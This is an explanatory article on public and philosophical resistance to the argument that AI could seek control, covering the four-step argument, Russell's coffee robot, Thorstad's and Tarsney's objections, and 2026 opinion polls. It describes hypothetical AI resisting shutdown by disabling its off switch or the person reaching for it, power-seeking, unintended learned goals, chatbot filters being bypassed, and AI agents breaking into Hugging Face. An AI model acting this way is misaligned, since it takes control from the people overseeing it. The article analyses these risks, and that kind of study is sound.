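# Public resistance to the argument that AI could seek control

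## The control argument and the ways of dismissing it

Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work. Some researchers argue that such machines could come to seek control, and that people might be unable to stop them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned as early as 1960 that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. Many people who hear the argument today reject it, or agree with it and carry on as before. Some philosophers who have studied it closely also reject it.

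The outcome described in the control argument is an AI takeover, in which AI systems, rather than the people using them, hold decisive power over humanity. The argument's defenders usually count this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Misuse, where people use AI to do harm, is a separate worry, and a person can have either worry without the other.

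The control argument has four steps.

1. People may build machines far more capable than they are.
2. Training may give those machines goals that nobody chose.
3. For most goals it helps to gain resources and to stay switched on, so the machines may seek control as a means to whatever else they are after.
4. People may be unable to stop them.

Every step contains the word "may", so the argument can establish only a possibility, and much depends on how likely it is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, splits the same reasoning into six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a rough probability. Multiplied together, these came to about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. His extra premises are that companies and governments will have strong incentives to build such systems, which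 belongs with step 1, and that the loss of human power would be a catastrophe, which most people take for granted.

The blog post *The basic case for doom* makes a similar calculation with four slightly different steps. It gives them probabilities of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, which multiply to about 6%. A doubter who gives each step a one in ten chance would get one in ten thousand by the same method, without calling any step absurd.

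Step 1 is the industry's declared aim. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, 2026) points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all said they want to build human-level or superhuman AI. Step 2 rests on how engineers make these systems. They adjust a very large network of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line as with ordinary software. The scoring does not determine what the network will pursue in situations absent from its training. In one small experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It also learned to collect keys, and when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

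Step 3 sounds the strangest, but it has the most everyday example. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). The robot cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch or get rid of anyone who might reach for the switch. This reason does not depend on hatred or fear of death.

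Russell later made the point mathematically in a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. For example, suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and *p* is the probability that a person switches it off on the way. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it first disables the person, so disabling the person gives the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above zero.

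That much is beyond dispute, but it proves less than it seems to, because the robot's objective could also include a penalty *c* for harming someone. Disabling the person would then yield 1 − *c*, and the robot would do it only if *p* were greater than *c*. Most of the serious argument about step 3 is over whether trained machines will care enough about people to make *c* large enough. Defenders of the control argument respond by returning to step 2, since nobody can set *c* directly. Russell himself thought the problem could be solved. He argued that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their reaching for the switch is evidence that it is about to do something they would hate.

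### Dismissal and disagreement

Dismissing the control argument means rejecting it or setting it aside, for good reasons or bad. People do this in three distinct ways, and a reply that works against one is often useless against the others.

Some people dismiss the argument by denying one of its steps. "It will never happen" denies step 1, "a computer only does what we tell it" denies step 2, and "just unplug it" denies step 4. Russell gave short answers to two of these in 2016. He said a superintelligent machine would have anticipated being unplugged. He answered those who were sure that such machines would never exist with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, one day before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can be confidently wrong, which no one disputed, but it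 doesn't show how often such confidence turns out to be right.

Other people dismiss the argument because of its genre or source, without considering its steps. They say that it sounds like a film or earlier prophecies of doom, or that it comes from companies with something to sell. These remarks make good counter-narratives, which are short, widely repeated accounts of why nobody needs to believe the warnings. They are not always unreasonable, because a listener who cannot check a technical argument has little to go on besides who is making it and how similar claims have turned out. But the inference is easy to get wrong. Russell also thinks Hollywood's spontaneously evil robots are silly, and his example of a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee does not require the robot to be evil.

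Other people accept the argument but give it no weight. A voter may tell a pollster that AI could end humanity, then not consider that risk when choosing a candidate. More proof of steps 1 to 4 will not change that voter's choice, because the voter already accepts them.

Reasoned disagreement differs from all of these because the objector takes up the reasons people have given for a step and shows where they fall short. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) is a good example. Katja Grace, who takes the risk seriously, first outlines the case and then lists the holes she sees in it. A reasoned objector can also reject the control argument outright, as the philosopher David Thorstad does. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he identifies exactly where he stops agreeing with it.

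Thorstad objects to step 3, which he thinks runs together three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, for a wide range of goals; that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue power; and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Defenders tend to argue for the first claim, which is the weakest, and then assume the third, which is the strongest. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In the terms of the coffee example, his *c* is high. He grants that training goes somewhat wrong all the time, but he wants a reason to expect it to go so wrong that a machine would sacrifice humanity for its other aims. He finds that the standard examples, such as the agent with the keys, involve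 very simple systems.

Thorstad also told GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weaker evidence than he suggests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) warned against reading much into models that express a desire for power, since they may only be repeating their training text. The same caution applies when a model expresses moral objections. Still, the exchange counts against one old account of the danger, in which a machine wrecks the world because it takes an instruction too literally.

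In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, takes a position between the camps. The paper models an agent making choices in a decision tree, with its final goals drawn at random to represent our ignorance of them. In this model, power is useful for most goals. But many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals, because each opens up possibilities that the other closes, and in those cases the theory predicts nothing. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This should concern Thorstad's side, because step 4 is about such agents. Tarsney acknowledges not knowing how much weight the whole argument deserves.

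Denial and disagreement can be hard to tell apart. Someone who asks "Why would it want to?" may be trying to end the conversation, or may be raising Thorstad's objection in short form. The way to tell is to answer the question and see whether the answer makes any difference to the person who asked.

### What calling it a meme would mean

Advocates tired of hearing the same few replies sometimes call the resistance "memetic". The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a piece of culture that people copy from one another, roughly as organisms copy genes. Tunes, catchphrases and beliefs are all memes. Some spread because they are true and useful, and others because they are short or funny, or because repeating them makes the speaker look sensible.

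Calling resistance memetic is a claim about how it spreads, namely that people say "it's all hype" because they heard someone say it and it went down well. That may be true, and evidence could bear on it, but it doesn't determine whether the warnings are hype. Children learn the multiplication table by copying, and the table is still right. The control argument is a meme in the same sense, and people have been repeating its best-known image, the machine that turns everything into paperclips, since 2003. An advocate who uses "memetic" as a refutation is discrediting a view because of its source, which advocates object to when others do it to them.

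### Whether the argument is intuitive

People who have spent years making the basic case disagree about whether it is hard to follow. If it is, that alone might explain much of the resistance. They argued about this in the comments on Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, posted in December 2022 on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, wrote that he had been trying since about 2017 to persuade his colleagues that ordinary people understand the case easily. He had tried it on Uber drivers, random academics and strangers at social events. His one-sentence version was that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble.

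Others on the forum reported different results. One said he had tried the argument on family, friends and acquaintances, mostly Russians and some Europeans, and almost none of them had understood it. Another claimed that more than half of the people he talked to at parties in Britain took the risk seriously after a single conversation. A third agreed with Critch about the simple version of the argument but said that the common objections (it won't come in our lifetimes, software can't touch the physical world, alignment looks easy) need longer and odder answers. He added that it is also remarkably easy to persuade people that aliens visit Earth.

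These anecdotes come from people with a stake in the answer, and their listeners may have just been polite. The anecdotes are also compatible, because Critch's sentence contains steps 1 and 4 but skips steps 2 and 3. It will seem obvious to a listener who never asks why a clever machine would cause trouble, but one who does ask needs the missing steps, which even insiders find hard to explain. Veedrac, in *Veedrac's Shortform*, recalls a challenge to LessWrong's members to state a clear argument for the risk, and surprise at how badly formed the answers were. Linch, reviewing earlier introductions in *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026), blames the writing for having too much jargon, too many quarrels with other advocates, and a science fiction tone that was perhaps fair once but is now unnecessary. Better writing would help, though it is hard to see how it would resolve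 Thorstad's question about the bank.

### How the argument reached the public

The general public mostly heard the conclusion before the reasoning behind it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The blog roundup *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence* took its title from the statement. Because the statement gave no reasons for its claim, its force came entirely from its signatories, and readers who distrusted them had no reason to consider it further.

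*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case at book length for general readers in September 2025. Before publication, Soares reported in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that early readers had been much more positive than he expected, and that five of about seven national security professionals he had approached gave strong praise. He acknowledged that these responses were filtered, since most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, some of whom praised the book in private.

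By autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters they feared such outcomes, and people leaving AI companies had begun to issue warnings. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He expected to be accused of seeking publicity. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in the statement, which Jain quotes in *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, and he said that executives tone down their fears for the press. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, backed him the same day, as did Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and was staying there. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%.

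That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. On Monday 14 September Bilal Chughtai, another safety researcher who had left Google DeepMind, published a warning similar to the four steps. In the passages quoted in the Hindustan Times article *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*, he says that companies may soon build systems far beyond human ability, that he is not confident these systems will do what people want, and that they may escape control. He does not explain why they would try to escape it. In place of step 3, he cites the July 2026 break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents.

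President Donald Trump wrote on social media that the industry's call for regulation was a "hoax", according to Cyprus Mail's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). This dismisses the argument because of its source, regardless of which of its four steps are true.

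## How many people reject the argument

From 13 to 15 September 2026, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Trump posted his "hoax" remark on 14 September, while the survey was under way. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, from the Russian news agency Interfax, reports that 15% called the risk very small, 7% saw no risk and 15% did not know. So 22% dismissed the danger as very small or nonexistent. Among Trump's voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk.

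Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released two weeks later on 30 September, asked a different question and got nearly the same split. It found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Among people who gave an opinion, about 26% were dismissive in both polls. Quinnipiac's totals of 73% against 25% are further apart than Public First's 63% against 22% almost entirely because fewer people were undecided, 2% of Quinnipiac's sample compared with 15% of Public First's.

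Three other national polls from the same month measured unease about AI but didn't ask about human survival. The one closest to the control argument is CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), for which YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. But AI can harm people in ways that fall far short of a takeover, such as when a self-driving car runs someone over.

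Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending 20 September. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, in The Straits Times, reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same share put safe development ahead of staying in front of other countries. A slowdown in development would be good according to 55%, and bad according to 13%. Quinnipiac's figure is also 73%, by coincidence, but it is the only one of the three that concerns survival.

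The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Boston 25 News reported that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. Those respondents do not necessarily accept the argument that AI could seek control, because people can want oversight of something they think is safe.

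### Outside the United States

On the same days, Public First also put its question to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax, reports that between 55% and 65% of people, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. Americans, at 22%, were among the least dismissive of the six publics. They were also more likely to choose the most extreme answer, "almost certain". 17% of Americans chose it, compared with a six-country average of 12%, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five countries.

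French opinion was close to American opinion overall. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reports that 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk and only 6.3% saw no danger. It also reports that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to see such a risk.

On 10 September, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). That month it also reported growing worry about AI (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*). YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October, found that people's concerns centred on privacy and trust rather than extinction, and that half the country used AI every week despite them.

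LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four Britons said the warnings had led them to use AI less or, in fewer cases, to give it up. In the same poll, 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards existed, and 18% wanted to stop developing them altogether. What people tell pollsters about cutting down is poor evidence of what they do, but the answers of those who said they had cut down or quit at least show that the warnings had reached them and that they were willing to say so.

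The most recent of these polls is Russian, and it asked about control directly. The firm Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that AI's further development might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) gives 18% for definitely justified, 41% for rather justified, 24% for rather exaggerated, 7% for definitely exaggerated and 10% undecided. (The newspaper's text says that more than 60% found the fears justified. The two figures add up to 59%, and no amount of rounding gets them past 60.)

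Younger Russians were more dismissive than older ones. Among those aged 18 to 29, 41% called the fears exaggerated, compared with 24% of those over 60. The share who called them justified rose with each age group, from 49% to 55%, 62% and 68%. The American polls do not support the idea that people who grew up with the technology are less afraid of it. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60, and CBS News found that views did not follow age closely. In Opinium's British poll, about a third of 18-to-34-year-olds had cut down on AI or stopped using it, a higher share than in the population as a whole. AP-NORC asked about the speed of development and Russian Field asked about losing control, so the countries may differ less than these results suggest.

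### Why the figures differ

Far more people dismissed the risk in older polls. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth, a question YouGov has asked many times. In April 2023, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 23% not very and 17% not at all. YouGov repeated the question in November 2023, and in March 2026 it asked almost the same question with "a technology" in place of AI. The table compares these results with the later polls that let respondents say no. Its last column excludes people with no opinion.

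| Poll | Date and sample | What people judged | Worried, or see a risk | Dismiss it | No opinion | Dismissive share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023, 20,810 US adults | AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% | 40% | 13% | 47% |
| YouGov | November 2023, 1,989 US adults | AI will cause the end of the human race | 43% | 47% | 11% | 52% |
| YouGov | March 2026, US adults | A technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% | 45% | 14% | 52% |
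| Public First, in Interfax | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 22% | 15% | 26% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, US adults | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | 25% | 2% | 26% |
| Russian Field, in Komsomolskaya Pravda | 3–6 November 2026, 1,800 Russian adults | AI may escape human control | 59% | 31% | 10% | 34% |

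In polls, the dismissive share of Americans with an opinion halved between March and September 2026. Opinion probably did move, but much of the drop comes from differences in wording. Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is hedged twice and describes only a threat, while YouGov asked about the end of humanity. Someone who gives AI a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone can consistently be concerned about the first and unconcerned about the second.

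In September 2026, YouGov repeated its 2023 question. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, so 39% of liberals and 56% of conservatives were unconcerned or had no opinion. Unless moderates were more worried than liberals, about four in ten Americans or more did not say they were concerned. In Quinnipiac's poll, the figure was 27%. Both polls date from the same month, so most of the difference must come from how the pollsters asked the question.

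The word "concerned" mixes how likely people think something is with how bad it would be. Homeowners, for example, are concerned about fire even if they don't expect one. Asking whether extinction is likely should separate the two, and it can produce much lower numbers. In Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Three months earlier, 41% of adults had told YouGov they were concerned about a technology causing human extinction.

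But asking whether something is likely, rather than whether people are concerned about it, does not always change the result much. In a second survey in April 2023, YouGov asked about likelihood and concern separately, and 44% called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely, close to the share who were concerned about it. People can easily answer "somewhat likely" when they are merely unwilling to rule extinction out. A condition in the question can raise agreement too. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People can agree with that even if they fully expect proper safeguards or have never worried about AI.

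Public First's middle option matters even more for the headlines. "Moderate risk" was the most popular answer in its American poll, at 26%, and makes up two fifths of the total in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). People without a settled view tend to choose the middle of a scale. A moderate risk that AI destroys humanity would be among the most important facts about the century, and it seems doubtful that a quarter of the country had reached that conclusion and carried on as usual. Many of them probably chose the answer because it sounded mild. If the moderates count for neither side, 37% see a serious danger and 22% dismiss it. The worried still outnumber the dismissive but are no longer a majority.

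Respondents also tend to accept whatever a question assumes, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. In its poll, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and did not offer "neither" as an answer. Only 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, yet 11% of the same sample said they had no concern at all about human survival when that was a listed answer. Most people who would reject a question's premise evidently do so only when the listed answers include that option.

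Russian Field's question named both verdicts, justified and exaggerated. That may be why a larger share of its respondents were dismissive than in the September polls from the United States. Equally, Russians may be more sceptical, or opinion may have shifted in the two months after the warnings. Pollsters could test this by asking Americans the Russian question. YouGov's British question about a "realistic or unrealistic prospect" is balanced in the same way, and more pollsters should copy it.

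How the pollsters found their respondents is less of a worry than it may seem. Most online polls use people who have signed up to take surveys, and some of them click through without reading. Careless answers distort the rarest options most, so Public First's 7% for "no risk" and 17% for "almost certain" are less reliable than its totals. AP-NORC avoids this problem by drawing its sample from a panel that NORC recruits at random. It did not ask about extinction, but 64% of its respondents think AI is progressing too fast, so they are at least not obviously calmer than the people in the online polls.

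The margins of error don't show which poll is better. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual margin is about 0.98/√*n*. This gives 2.2 percentage points for Public First's 2,064 people and 2.31 for Russian Field's 1,800, which match the margins they reported. It gives 2.1 points for AP-NORC's 2,140 people, but AP-NORC reported 2.9, presumably because it allowed for the extra uncertainty from weighting the answers to match the population. So the most carefully drawn sample has the widest margin of the three. All three margins are also small compared with the effect of question wording, which can shift the result by fifteen or twenty points.

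### What has moved since 2023

The longest series on American attitudes to AI shows one jump and then almost nothing. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) tracks whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The concerned were 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then 52% in 2023. Since then the figure has been 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. (The parties traded places underneath that flat line.)

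In other repeated polls, concern about AI fell and then rose again. The share who told Gallup (2026) that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, when another 52% thought harm and good were about equal. On YouGov's question about extinction, concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November and 36% by early December 2024 (1,110 respondents, as reported by MarketingProfs). YouGov reports that it then rose between March and June 2025. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives.

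Between the 2023 polls, the share of Americans who were not concerned rose from 40% to 47%, and the share not concerned at all rose from 17% to 23%. This happened even though the Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction between the polls, with hundreds of experts warning that the danger was real. Some of the increase may be due to the polling method, since the April question came third in a three-question poll and the earlier questions could have made people more worried. Still, these results show no sign that a prominent warning reduces dismissal, even briefly. By the later poll, ChatGPT had also been available for a year without serious harm to most of its users.

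That makes the timing of the September 2026 polls important. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) noted that Public First was polling people while the news was full of warnings from current and former Anthropic employees. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. If that week's news influenced people's answers, their worry might fade as it did in 2024.

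Polls give mixed evidence on whether concern about AI is rising. Reuters/Ipsos found 39% saying that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, but the change was within the poll's margin of error. Quinnipiac found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a rapid rise in concern in its poll for The Economist of 18 to 21 September. Answers to general questions about harm also reflect worries about jobs, schools and electricity bills, so they could easily stay the same while fear of extinction rose. To measure the effect of the news, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before Coxon's resignation, shortly after it, and again once the story had died down.

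### What a dismissive answer means

In the United States in autumn 2026, about a quarter of adults with an opinion dismissed a threat to human survival when the question set a low bar. When asked about the end of the human race, perhaps four in ten or more, including the undecided, did not report concern. Very few people rejected the idea outright. In Public First's poll, 7% of Americans said there was no risk. The same answer came from 6.3% of the French, and 7% of Russians said the fears were definitely exaggerated. The highest figure was Quinnipiac's 11% for "not concerned at all", about half of what YouGov found with a stricter question in late 2023 and March 2026.

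These polls don't measure how many people reject the control argument, because the pollsters asked about its conclusion but not its steps. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity because a dictator will use it to design a plague counts among Quinnipiac's 73%, but may think the idea of machines seeking control is nonsense. There may be many such people, since more of Quinnipiac's respondents feared misuse than autonomous agents. If so, more people reject steps 2 and 3 than the headline figures suggest.

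The poll could also overstate how many people reject the argument. Carlsmith first put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Someone who agreed with him could honestly choose "very small" from Public First's list, since 5% is a small number, or "significant", since it is a huge risk to take with everybody's life. If they chose "very small", they would be counted among the people who dismiss the argument, because the scale can't distinguish them from a doubter who multiplies four small probabilities and gets one in ten thousand.

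People who say they are unconcerned do not necessarily reject the argument. When an Associated Press reporter asked Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, about AI, he brought up the film *Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone who feels this way might tell a pollster either that he is very concerned or that he has stopped worrying, and mean much the same thing.

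These figures don't show people's reasons. In Public First's American poll, 26% thought that AI leaders' warnings of human extinction were marketing and 22% saw little or no risk, but the totals don't show how far the two groups overlap. A person can believe that an executive is exaggerating to sell a product and still be afraid of it, so the totals don't establish that suspicion of the companies explains why some people see little or no risk.

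## The belief that machines have no aims of their own

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about AI and extinction, then asked whether they agreed with it and had them briefly explain why in their own words. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers the 342 people who disagreed, a little under a third of the sample.

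One researcher sorted the answers into themes, and a second, David Moss, checked the sorting. An answer could count towards more than one theme. The researchers counted only what people stated explicitly, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI would cause extinction. The last column of the table, which is not part of the original study, shows which step of the control argument each theme denies.

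| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Step it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | None |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The conclusion, with no step named |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Step 1, for now |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | Step 2 or step 4 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | None |
| AI is not sentient, intelligent or autonomous enough | 5.0% | Step 1 or step 3 |
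| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | None |
| AI has no body | 0.6% (two people) | Step 4 |

The most common complaint was about priorities, prompted by the sentence placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to the comparison, and others brought up climate change, which the sentence doesn't mention. In the younger half of the group, 43.3% raised other priorities, compared with 27.8% in the older half. Moss found this gap while checking for many possible differences, and wanted a larger study to confirm it. Someone who thinks nuclear war is more urgent may still accept all four steps of the argument.

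The 23.4% who flatly denied extinction are a share of the people who disagreed with the statement, and include only those who gave this as their reason. Moss explained this to a reader of the study who had taken the figure to mean that only 23% of the public disbelieve in the risk. He added that in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 13% of people put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and around 30% put it between 0 and 4%. Some of those who flatly denied extinction were also worried about AI for other reasons. One thought governments using AI on their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue machine.

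The reply "not yet" was nearly as common. One person couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably, and concluded that the danger was a long way off. Moss noticed that many people treated the weakness of present AI as reason enough not to worry now. But step 1 concerns machines that nobody has built, so this reason is incomplete without a forecast, either that such machines are very far away or that people will have time to react when they arrive. Some people gave one, including a person who expected no threat of extinction from AI in the next hundred years, but others wrote only about what AI can do now.

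In the Rethink Priorities survey, about 30 people said that AI would stay under control, and about 17 said it lacked the feelings, intelligence or independence to do harm. Together they make up at most one in seven of those who disagreed, and about 4% of all respondents. The real number is probably higher, since the answers were short and the coders counted only the reasons people stated. But Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents from Prolific, which pays people to take surveys, and did not weight the answers to match the population. The median age of those who disagreed was 30. Moss also warned that people may not know their own reasons, and may keep objecting even after someone answers their stated objection. The study is therefore more useful for identifying objections than for measuring how common each one is.

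That evidence is also dated. ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and nobody seems to have asked a large group of doubters the same open question since. The closest survey is Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), which asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high or low to give their main reason in their own words. Only 6% had rated the risks low, too few for Pew to analyse, so its account of the risks comes entirely from the 57% who rated them high. Of these, 27% wrote about AI eroding human skills and connections, 18% about false information, 17% about people's ability to control AI, and 11% about crime and other ill use. Even the 17% were not necessarily thinking of machines with aims, as the example answer Pew prints is about society being too slow to regulate. Mentions of machines' own aims are therefore hard to find in the public's unprompted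 answers, from either worried or dismissive people.

### The objection, premise by premise

The short answers about programming and feelings are pieces of a longer argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A machine does only what people tell it to do.
2. Wanting something takes a mind, and machines don't have minds.
3. So a machine has no aims of its own.
4. So any danger from a machine comes from the people who make it or use it.

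Most machines that people have owned have no aims of their own. A lift, for example, does not want to reach the fourth floor. People who apply the same rule to AI are generalising from long experience, and it takes an argument to show where the rule fails.

People don't tell a machine everything it does. Programmers give a chess program the rules and the goal of winning, but they don't tell it which moves to play. Strong chess programs beat the people who wrote them, which would be impossible if they could play only the moves those people had thought of. Developers specify even less for a trained network, because they don't write down how it should judge a position either. One person in the 2023 study argued that companies clearly do control AI, since they have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. The filters do show that developers have a good deal of influence over what their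 systems do. But users have been talking chatbots past those filters for as long as the filters have existed, and step 2 requires only that developers' control have some gap like this where it matters.

Obedience would not make a machine safe in any case. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, recall King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. He got exactly what he had asked for. (Language models are much better than the Midas story suggests at working out what people mean, as Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o showed. Whether they act on it every time is a different matter.)

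The second premise, that only something with a mind can want things, is what makes the control argument sound silly. Chess is again a useful example. A simple chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on for several moves ahead. It scores each final position by how good it is for its own side. Then it works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that leaves the program worst off, and plays the move whose worst outcome has the highest score. If the opponent does something unexpected, the program repeats the calculation and looks for another way to win.

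A chess program can pursue a goal without enjoying winning or dreading losing. It picks actions according to where they lead, and when circumstances change it picks different actions that lead to the same result. It can also acquire intermediate aims that nobody gave it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, started with only the rules. It learned to protect its queen because players who lose their queen tend to lose the game. Some people will say that this isn't real wanting, but the choice of word doesn't change how the program plays or how likely it is to win.

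The control argument requires aims only in this thin sense. Swoboda and colleagues do not include consciousness among the premises of the reasoning behind it. They add getting better at thinking and keeping one's present goals to the resources and continued operation of step 3. All of these help because of what they lead to, just as keeping the queen does, so a machine would not have to feel anything about them.

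Still, the chess program is weaker evidence than advocates sometimes want it to be. It doesn't try to stop anyone from switching it off, even when it is one move from checkmate, because it considers only chess moves and predicts only what happens on the board. Its programmers also gave it the aim of winning. A sceptic can therefore accept that machines can have aims but argue that those aims come from us and stay within the limits we set. This is a much better objection. It depends on how training turns out and how much of the world these systems can act on, not on whether they have feelings, so evidence can count for or against it. The agent that went on collecting keys is slight evidence against it, while Thorstad's complaint that such examples involve very simple systems counts in its favour.

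### What people believe about machine minds

Psychologists who study how people think about other minds distinguish agency, which covers planning and self-control, from experience, which covers feelings such as pain and pleasure. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault when AI causes harm, measured beliefs about both. Participants rated, on separate scales from 0 to 100, how far the AI systems they used in their own lives can make plans and work towards goals, exercise self-control, feel pain, and feel pleasure. Someone could consistently rate planning at 80 and pain at 0. If pollsters put these questions next to one about the risk of a takeover, they could see whether people who dismiss the risk doubt that AI can plan or doubt that it can feel.

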